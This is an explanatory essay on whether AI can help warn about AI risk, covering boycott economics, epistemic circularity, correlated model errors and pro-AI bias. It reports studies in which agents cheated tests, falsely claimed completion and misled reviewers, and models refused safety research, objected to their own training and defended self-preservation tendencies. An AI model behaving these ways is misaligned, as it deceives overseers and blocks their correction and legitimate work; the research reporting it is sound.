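A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year. The estimate investors were using put OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at about $40 billion in August 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) put it at roughly $50 billion for September, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported no change two months later. The table shows what OpenAI would lose if everyone in each group had been paying $20 a month and stopped.

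| Subscribers who cancel | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $40 billion | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 | 6 billionths | 4.8 billionths |
| 200,000 | $48 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 1.2 million | $288 million | 0.72% | 0.58% |
| 4.5 million | $1.08 billion | 2.7% | 2.2% |

The bottom two rows are far too high as estimates of the boycott's cost, since most ChatGPT users don't pay. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, assumed that 5% do, in which case 1.2 million people leaving would cost OpenAI about $14 million a year. Alberto imagined 10 million people leaving, 500,000 of them subscribers, and called the result "a rounding error". He put the loss at 0.33% of the company's $30 billion revenue target for 2026, though it would be $120 million a year, or 0.4%.

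The publicity may have affected OpenAI more than the lost revenue did. The organisers say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted to his staff that he had handled the Pentagon deal badly. They also say that uninstalls of the app rose by almost 600% after the deal, while Alberto gives a figure of 295% for the United States. Neither figure separates uninstalls prompted by the campaign from those prompted by anger at the deal itself. Dana Fisher, a sociologist cited by Attack of the Fanboy, thinks that a small number of cancellations rarely sways a company but that enough of them can put it under pressure.

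### Does one subscription matter morally?

Six billionths sounds like nothing, but the harm that some warners have in mind is enormous. Take Hubinger's figure from earlier, a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. Suppose that OpenAI were responsible for all of that risk, and that the risk rose and fell in exact proportion to its revenue. With eight billion people alive, one subscription would account for about five expected deaths:

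0.1 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.000000006 ≈ 5

This result isn't believable, because other companies are building similar systems and investors could easily cover a small loss of revenue. If the risk were a million times less sensitive to one company's revenue, the answer would be five millionths of a death. Nobody knows how sensitive it is, and it can't be worked out from the size of OpenAI's revenue. The same reasoning also supports subscribing, since $240 worth of help could easily outweigh the harm if it made a warning even very slightly more likely to bring about a good law.

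Some philosophers would object to judging the subscription by its separate effect. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if nobody could notice the effect of any one of them. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) considered driving a fuel-hungry car for fun on a Sunday and found no principle that made it wrong because of global warming. He thought people's real duty was to get governments to act. By his standard, a subscriber who campaigns for AI regulation is doing what she should, but by Parfit's argument, she has a reason to cancel if subscribers together do serious harm. She might also refuse to pay, whatever effect her payment has, simply because she wants no part in the business, as a pacifist might refuse to own shares in an arms maker.

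The usual reply is that abstaining makes people who warn about AI less informed and less heard. The first claim has some merit. A critic who last tried a chatbot in 2023 will probably describe faults that developers have since fixed and miss the new ones. Bowman, who largely refuses to pay, still uses commercial models through his university because he thinks he has to use them to understand them and teach others about them. This justifies testing a model, and perhaps paying for a month or two to do so, but not having it draft the warning, which teaches the writer much less about where the model fails.

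The claim about being heard is more doubtful. AI may help a writer publish more, or write more clearly in a second language. But quitting can get attention too, because friends ask why, as the first forum contributor pointed out. The climate experiments suggest that someone who warns about AI and wants others to quit would be more convincing if he quit first. Attari's advice in Behavioral Scientist is less strict, because a person could always give up something more. She recommends doing what one can and talking about it. A writer could follow that advice by telling readers what he uses AI for, what he has stopped using it for and whom he pays.

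## Can a system that may be unreliable help assess its own danger?

A system that may be unreliable can help assess its own danger if people can check its work without trusting it. Readers can redo a sum or open a cited study even if they distrust the model that supplied it. A model's claim that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, is much less useful to them if they have no other evidence.

### The trustworthiness dilemma

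A critic who thinks such help is impossible can argue like this:

1. The AI that helped with the warning is either trustworthy or untrustworthy.
2. If it is trustworthy, AI is not dangerous and the warning is unfounded.
3. If it is untrustworthy, its help is worthless.
4. So either the warning is unfounded or the help was worthless.

However, a model can be trustworthy on some tasks and not others. It may add up a hospital's patient numbers correctly every time and still judge the hospital's safety poorly. A writer who knows this can use the model for the sums and ignore its safety assessment.

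A warning about AI risk can still be well founded if the model assessing it is trustworthy, since the warning may be about a different and more capable system. Some warnings even depend on models being reliable, such as the warning that AI could help someone build a weapon, because that person wants accurate advice.

An untrustworthy model can still give useful help if people can check what it tells them without trusting it. Suppose a convicted burglar tells a woman that anyone could open her back door with a bank card. She has no reason to trust him, but she can try it herself. If the card doesn't open the door, her house might still be easy to rob in some other way.

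The dilemma does apply to some writers. Someone who claims that today's models mislead people about AI, but whose only evidence is a model's output, has no good reason to trust that evidence if the claim is true. The same problem arises when people rely on a model's output as evidence that AI is safe, which matters because AI companies increasingly use their models to help test the next ones.

### Checking a gauge against itself

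Philosophers call it epistemic circularity when someone relies on a source to establish that source's own reliability. William Alston's "Epistemic Circularity" (1986) discussed this problem for the senses. To show that eyesight is reliable, a person might compare what people reported seeing with what was there, but she would have to look to find out what was there. Alston argued that she could still be justified if eyesight is in fact reliable. He later acknowledged that this settles little, because a fortune-teller could say the same about a crystal ball.

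Jonathan Vogel's "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000) gives the best-known example. Roxanne has never checked whether the fuel gauge in her car works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After weeks of this, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping. He used it against theories that count a belief as knowledge simply because a reliable process produced it, since under those theories Roxanne seems to gain knowledge that she plainly hasn't earned. A gauge stuck on "full" would have given her the same perfect record, so to find out whether hers is reliable, she would have to measure the fuel in some other way.

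Stewart Cohen's "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002) showed how hard it is to ban this kind of reasoning. Suppose people can learn from a source before they know whether it is reliable. Then a woman who sees a table that looks red can conclude that it is red, and therefore that it isn't a white table under a red lamp. She has ruled out that possibility without checking the lighting, which seems too easy. But if she has to prove that her eyesight is reliable before she can learn anything from it, she may never be able to start.

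Nobody can do without the senses, but people who use a language model can put it aside and consult a library, a colleague or an experiment. Asking the model whether it is sure is more like Roxanne checking the gauge by looking at it again. Asking twice can expose a mistake, because if the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But if they agree, the model may still have made the same mistake twice.

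### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic faced this problem in September 2026, when it published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works entirely alone. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

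Claude did much of the measuring when Anthropic studied how far AI had automated its staff's tasks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

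The result matters to people who warn about AI because it suggests that AI is taking over the work of building more capable AI. If Claude tends to give itself too much credit, the index exaggerates that trend. Using a separate Claude model as the judge may not help much, since it could easily share the tendency. This would be correlated error, in which several sources are wrong for the same reason, such as shared training data.

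The 26% also depends on where the judge draws the line between doing large chunks of a task and doing most of it. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, so a slightly more generous judge could move a lot of it across that line even if nobody at Anthropic did anything differently.

Anthropic hasn't quite made Roxanne's mistake, because its index measures how much work Claude does, not how often Claude is right. Someone would make her mistake by arguing that Claude must be good enough to rate research because it leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the challenges Anthropic acknowledges include the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, which is part of this problem.

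One independent check would be to ask the researchers who did the work to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and then publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed. But people can be unreliable judges too. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that used a staff survey as evidence about risk. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

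METR has since conducted an outside study of a closely related matter, the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Over about 11 weeks ending in late October, it studied the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. It relied mainly on benchmark scores, which had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated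 those answers as very weak evidence.

These findings make it more believable that Claude does a large share of Anthropic's research, but they don't confirm the 26%, because a company can speed up a great deal with AI that only assists. Staff told METR that they still mostly used AI to assist them.

Most readers also have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and Infobae reported that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations,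 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Even with these limits, METR's evaluation is a much better check than asking another copy of Claude.

### What a model's opinion is worth

Bayes' rule, which showed how little the success of Shumer's essay says about future jobs, can also put a value on a model's bare opinion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from some AI system is high. She asks a model, which would say "the risk is high" 90% of the time if the risk were high and 80% of the time if it were not. The model says that the risk is high. Her new estimate should be:

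(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.09 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 11%

If 100 of 1,000 such systems are very risky, and the model raises the alarm about 90 of those and 720 of the other 900, only 90 of its 810 alarms are correct. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a system is very risky from 10% to only about 11%. Although the model catches nine out of ten very risky systems, its alarms give the reader almost no information, because it would probably also raise the alarm about a system that isn't very risky.

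She would learn more from a low risk rating, because this model rarely gives one. It would lower her estimate from 10% to about 5%. With a model that seldom rates the risk as high, she would learn more from a high rating. If the model gave one 20% of the time when the risk was high and 5% of the time when it was not, a high rating would raise her estimate to about 31%. So before giving any weight to a model's assessment, a reader needs to know whether the model tends to rate the risk high or low, which researchers have to measure.

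Asking more models may not help either. If ten models as poor as the one in the first example all answered "high", and their errors were independent, her estimate would rise to about 27%. If they had all learned the same bias from the same training data, the other nine answers would add no evidence and her estimate should stay at 11%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research. Ten AI-written papers may each give evidence that a new system is safe, but if all ten depend on one unproven theory of how such systems behave, their combined evidence is much weaker than it looks.

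An unreliable model can still help by producing an argument that the reader can check. Suppose the hospital doctor's model reports that the triage software sorts 200 patients a day, and that the only nurse assigned to check its decisions works eight hours and needs three minutes for each one. Checking every decision would take 600 minutes and the nurse has 480, so at least 40 patients go unchecked. The doctor can count the patients, time the nurse and do the sum. Once she has done that, the model's false alarm rate no longer matters, because she is relying on her own measurements.

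The model still chose which facts to mention. If it left out a second nurse who checks decisions at night, every step the doctor checked would be correct, but her conclusion would be wrong. Bing Chat's editorial against AI showed how easily a model can argue for whichever side it is given. The doctor therefore has to look for missing facts as well as check the stated ones, and she can't leave that search entirely to the model.

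### Which work people can check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear standards of success, so experts reliably agree on the right answer, while fuzzy tasks lack such standards and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The worst are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because a human reviewer's approval is then weak evidence that the answer is right.

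The table ranks six tasks that go into a warning about AI, starting with the one that is easiest to check independently.

| Task | How to check it without trusting the model | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Redo the sum | A correct sum that answers the wrong question |
| Citations | Find the work and read the passage | Studies that the model left out |
| Code | Run it on cases with known answers | Faults that those cases don't trigger |
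| Experiments | Repeat them with new data | A test that doesn't measure the danger |
| Forecasts | Wait, then score a large number of them | Events too rare or distant to score |
| Philosophical argument | Question each premise and look for counterexamples | A false premise that everyone finds plausible |

The order is only rough, since a long mathematical proof can take experts weeks to check and a simple experiment may take an afternoon. Code ranks below citations because a model can sometimes interfere with the test. Bowkis and colleagues cite results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in spring 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Developers designed those tasks to provoke cheating, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, but they are a good reason to have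 someone other than the model write and run the tests.

Forecasts of catastrophe are especially hard to check. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 1%, against Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, and the decade passes safely. A safe decade had a 99% chance on the sceptic's view and a 90% chance if the risk was 10%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A model can build a record on questions that resolve within months, but someone must judge whether skill on those questions carries over to an unprecedented event.

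Philosophical arguments come last because no event ever settles them. One partly philosophical question is whether a system far more capable than people would keep the goals they gave it. A reader can check a model's argument about this only by thinking the question through, which takes much the same skill as producing the argument. Warnings about loss of control usually depend on such an argument, even when they consist mostly of figures and citations that anyone could look up.

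### Two studies of AI researchers

Claude Opus 4.8 did well at research in one study from the summer of 2026 and badly in another. Both studies are relevant to warnings about AI because they tested how useful a model can be when people can, or can't, score its progress automatically.

In the successful one, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to requests for harmful help. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and benchmarks already existed for all ten faults. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it on a small model for about half an hour and send the result to a separate program for scoring. For each benchmark, the program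 calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if there is even one benchmark that a method fails to improve. It also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

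For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced the faults but did not remove them, and in follow-up tests on sycophancy the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each researcher had spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

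Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, made the final decision on suspected cheating, so the 2.4% figure has some of the weakness of Anthropic's index. The hidden benchmarks are a better safeguard because the agents never saw them, although language models graded the answers on some of the study's tests.

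Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much vaguer work. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each one. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

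The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their early ideas were close to those of the original authors. The agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

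The agents also had to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Those verdicts gave an author little information, like the answers of the model that nearly always outputs "high". But their specific complaints were useful, and many matched problems that human reviewers raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. A person whose warning gets the same criticism can judge whether the criticism is right and, if so, start again.

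Because both studies used Opus 4.8, a difference between models can't explain the different results. The most likely explanation is the kind of work, although the studies also differed in many other ways. Chen and colleagues decided in advance what would count as success, and the agents learned within hours whether they were getting closer to it. Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to decide what evidence would answer the question. Someone writing a warning about AI could reasonably ask such a model to measure how often chatbots flatter their users, but has much less reason to rely on it to decide whether the results mean that future systems will escape human control.

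### Should AI do the safety research?

Some researchers hope that AI will go far beyond helping with warnings and eventually do most of the work of making more powerful AI safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first confirm that today's system isn't secretly working against them. That system then helps them gather evidence that its successor is safe, the successor does the same for the system after it, and people hand over more of the research each time.

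This differs slightly from Roxanne's reasoning because each system assesses a different one. But a mistake early in the chain can affect everything after it. Suppose, for illustration, that each safety assessment has a 5% chance of containing a serious unnoticed error. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such error would be about 40%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that using AI to assess AI risk could go wrong even if no AI system ever tries to deceive anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones that people miss. A model may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. In most sciences, later results eventually expose such errors, but here an error could go unnoticed until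 developers release a dangerous system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the plan outright in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI able to work out how to make superintelligence safe would itself be dangerously capable, and that nobody knows how to make such a system trustworthy. Yudkowsky has also argued elsewhere that people couldn't rely on checking its proposals, since experts already disagree about which human proposals are good. He and Soares are less worried about weaker systems that help researchers look inside stronger ones, but they think spotting a problem this way wouldn't tell anyone how to fix it.

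The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In "Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?" (2025), he separates experimental work from conceptual work, which is much harder to evaluate. He thinks AI could first speed up the experiments, and people could use the results to better oversee AI and understand what happens inside it before relying on it for conceptual work. This would require systems that don't sabotage the research, and enough time and money to do it properly. In "What's Important in 'AI for Epistemics'?" (2024), Lukas Finnveden looks more broadly at AI as a source of knowledge. He wants people to develop good ways of testing it on questions whose answers nobody can look up, before society comes to depend on it.

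Goldhaber goes furthest in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, suggesting that AI advisers could warn humanity about AI. His three conditions are that people trust the advisers, that the advisers deserve this trust by consistently using reliable methods, and that different advisers share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. If all three hold, he argues, the advisers would tell people to avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if and only if it is a real danger. He insists that nobody should build them to favour a particular answer, because that would destroy the trust that makes them useful.

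Reliable AI advisers would probably be right about the danger, but people would first have to find out whether they were reliable. Goldhaber lists this problem among his own reasons for doubt, along with AI companies' strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks. An adviser's record on medicine or economics would help people judge its reliability, but that record might not carry over to a subject in which its developer has so much at stake.

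Carlsmith's order of work seems the most sensible of these proposals, because it starts where people can still catch mistakes. The study by Chen and colleagues gives it some support. But nobody has yet shown that success on measurable faults leads to trustworthy answers on the conceptual questions, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that step will fail.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can still ask a model to check the calculations in a warning about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object to staking everyone's safety on work that nobody can verify, and a published warning doesn't do that. If the model's error misleads the author, critics can point out the mistake and the author can correct it. A false warning can still do harm, for example by delaying a useful medical system, but people can usually reverse the delay. They may not be able to reverse the release of a dangerous system that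 an AI wrongly judged safe.

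## What language models say about AI risk, and how they are biased

Most language models put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at around 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence for that figure, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Models also favour AI when they recommend careers or estimate salaries. This bias doesn't show that they play down AI's dangers, and it could even lead them to exaggerate some.

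### One question for 241 models

The earlier example used an invented model that nearly always rated the risk as high. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 real models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Such disempowerment would leave people alive but without control over their future. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so he could compare the models' answers with theirs.

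In November 2026, Kauk asked every model the question five times, without web access, and averaged its answers. Each model also gave a range for its estimate, chose the most likely cause from a list of four and briefly explained its answer. The exercise cost about $35.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median estimate | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
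| Middle 90% of estimates | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' estimates varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Averaging five answers from each model narrows the spread, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

The comparison doesn't show whether models are more worried than researchers. The median model's estimate was twice the median researcher's, but the researchers' mean was higher because some of them gave very high figures. The researchers also answered about three years earlier, when AI systems were much weaker. Nobody knows the true probability, so neither group's estimates can serve as the standard for judging the other's.

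Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers. Competition between companies or countries accounted for another 10%, accidents and poor safety practices for 1%, and malicious use for almost none. Job losses weren't on the list of causes, so the 10% figure isn't evidence for or against the main claim in Shumer's essay.

Kauk found that more expensive models gave higher estimates. After adjusting for other differences, a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% to 13.2% as the price of input rose from $0.03 to $16 per million tokens. Expensive models are usually more capable, so they might assess the danger better. Their training data might also include more of what people have written about it.

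Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points among later ones. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate, though it raised the top of the range.

Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified when developers trained the models to behave as intended. He doesn't think the models worked out the risk for themselves. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. He worries most that AI systems could give people the impression of a consensus about AI risk when human experts have none.

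Other researchers have found that models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly, so a capable model might base its estimate to some extent on what it can do. Kauk leaves this possibility open, and his data fit it without confirming it. One test he suggests is to keep published estimates out of a model's training data and see whether its answer changes.

Kauk's study used a single English prompt on one platform, with the default settings and no earlier conversation. A sycophantic chatbot might give a higher figure to someone who has spent an hour telling it how frightened she is. The survey question and people's answers to it may well have been in the training data, and Kauk cautions that a model's outputs are not beliefs.

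Readers also can't use the results to decide how much to change their own estimates, because a model that mostly repeats published opinion would give about the same answer whether the true risk were 1% or 50%.

### When 241 opinions count as two

Suppose 241 people measured the same table and nearly all of them got 180 centimetres. Their average would be very accurate if they had measured independently, but no more accurate than the tape measure if they had all used the same faulty one. The spread of their answers would look much the same either way, because a shared error shifts every answer in the same direction.

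Statisticians have a formula for situations in between. Suppose that each of n sources makes errors with the same variance, s², and that the errors of any two sources have the same correlation, r. The variance of their average is then:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent sources would have a variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be as accurate as the n correlated ones:

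m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 241 models and a correlation (r) of 0.5, this comes to 241 ÷ 121, or about two. The 0.5 is only illustrative, because measuring r takes many questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answer to Kauk's. His paper reports a reliability of 0.54, but that can't be used for r because it measures how consistently a model answers a repeated question.

| Correlation between errors | 9 sources count as | 241 sources count as |
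|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 241 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between sources is r, any number of them counts as at most 1 ÷ r independent sources. At a correlation of 0.39, going from nine models to 241 adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent source.

Kohli (2026) measured that correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. On three other sets of questions, they counted as between about 2.0 and 2.5.

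All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The most similar pair in Kohli's test was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. By the same formula, asking both gives the equivalent of about 1.25 independent opinions. *RoPoLL* (2026), which used 13 models to score other models' replies, found average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the data. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.4 to 2 independent judges.

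Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So the closer agreement Kauk found among newer models may reflect shared mistakes as much as progress toward the truth.

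Judging sentences is very different from forecasting extinction, so the correlation on Kauk's question could be lower than 0.39. It seems more likely to be higher, because no model can learn the answer from experience and many were probably trained on the same few surveys.

Human experts share errors too, because they read each other's work. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This estimate is probably too high, because the majority's answer was defined as correct, so mistakes that most annotators made weren't counted. The 1,321 researchers therefore count as far fewer than 1,321 independent opinions. But their answers range from 0% to 70%, which shows how unsettled the question is. Someone who asked five chatbots and got five answers near 10% could easily think it was settled.

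### Careers, salaries and degrees

Models are biased about AI's prospects. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) ran three experiments on 11 models, including mid-2026 versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

In the first test, each model answered 100 requests for advice about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups by listing its top five recommendations. The questions didn't mention AI, but it appeared in 75.18% of the lists. When it appeared, its average rank was 1.23, so it usually came first. AI was in nearly every list of subjects to study or businesses to start, but in only 41.45% of the investment lists. This doesn't prove bias, because nobody can say how often a good adviser would recommend AI. The questions also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, which may have encouraged fashionable answers.

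The salary experiment compared the models' estimates with recorded pay. Trabelsi and colleagues took 2,004 jobs from US government records and matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, industry and state. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.03% for AI jobs and 3.51% for the others, a gap of 7.52 percentage points. In a follow-up with 495 pairs of jobs, they swapped the titles within each pair and kept every other detail the same. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.17%, while the recorded pay for the AI jobs was only 2.66% higher.

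The benchmark is imperfect, though, because the records gave the standard wage for each type of job, which isn't necessarily what the employer paid. If employers often pay AI specialists more than the standard wage, some of the apparent overestimate isn't an error. The title swap shows that an AI job title raises a model's estimate, but not how much of the rise is a mistake.

The last experiment avoids that problem because it used a simple count. The models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications US colleges had awarded in AI and in neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. Relative to the actual numbers, their estimates were 28.47% higher for AI programmes than for the others. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 12.80% to 46.32%, and the gap fell to 14.57% for programmes that had a record from the year before. But the gap was in the same direction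 for all 11 models in both the salary and the degree experiments.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes. The training data contain a lot of enthusiasm about AI, developers instruct models to present themselves as AI assistants, and training on human ratings rewards answers that sound helpful and ambitious. The experiments didn't test any of these explanations.

### Does a model that favours AI play down its risks?

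A model can overestimate AI salaries without underestimating the risk of AI catastrophe. People can expect a technology to make money and still think it dangerous. Shumer, for example, told his readers to buy the best AI models and warned them about AI in the same essay. Models can also combine the two views, since they recommend AI careers and give a 10% chance of extinction or something similar.

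The salary and degree results fit at least two kinds of bias. A model might treat AI as good, in which case it would probably underestimate the harm. Or it might treat AI as important and overestimate the salaries, the number of students, the speed of progress and perhaps the danger. The experiments can't separate these biases, because high pay and popular courses are signs both that a field is good and that it is important.

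If the bias is about AI's importance, it could make some warnings too strong. Someone who asks how soon AI will replace paralegals needs to estimate how capable AI will become and how quickly law firms will adopt it. A model that overestimates the number of AI graduates might well overestimate both. Shumer's essay depended heavily on such claims. He says he brought them to Claude himself, but a model with this bias would also be poor at criticizing them.

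The best evidence for the other kind of bias is a 2025 study by Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, which Trabelsi and colleagues cite. It found that models expressed more positive attitudes than people do toward artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work). These attitudes bear more directly on risk than salary estimates do, but they aren't estimates of harm.

Developers also have an obvious commercial reason to make their models reassuring. A 10% chance of permanent catastrophe is not a reassuring answer, which is some evidence that they haven't tried. It isn't proof, since the same models might have answered 30% with different training.

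A better test would copy the title swap. Researchers could give models real accident reports, describe the faulty program as "an AI system" in half of them and "software" in the rest, and ask how many people were hurt. If the models consistently gave lower figures for AI, and those figures were too low, that would be good evidence that they understate its harms. But the test would only cover ordinary accidents, and the results might not carry over to extinction.

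### Sabotage and refusals

A more alarming kind of bias would be deliberate sabotage of research into the dangers of AI. Someone using a model to prepare a warning might never find out. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for such sabotage. They tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company: OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

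They found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed some of them found only false alarms. In most of these, a model had done something less than ideal for a sensible reason.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research, and did so much more often when it concerned safety-related behaviour than when it was general work such as improving a model's mathematics. Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The subject of the research mattered most, and whether it would change the model itself or a different one made no overall difference. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 objected to making AI less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing, sometimes arguing that these tendencies were worth keeping. They also objected to taking part in their own training, and to changes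 they described as too broad to make without human approval.

Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice during the institute's real work. Once, it refused to format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. The other time, it refused to help a researcher edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed after the researcher explained in writing why the work was important, but the early Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

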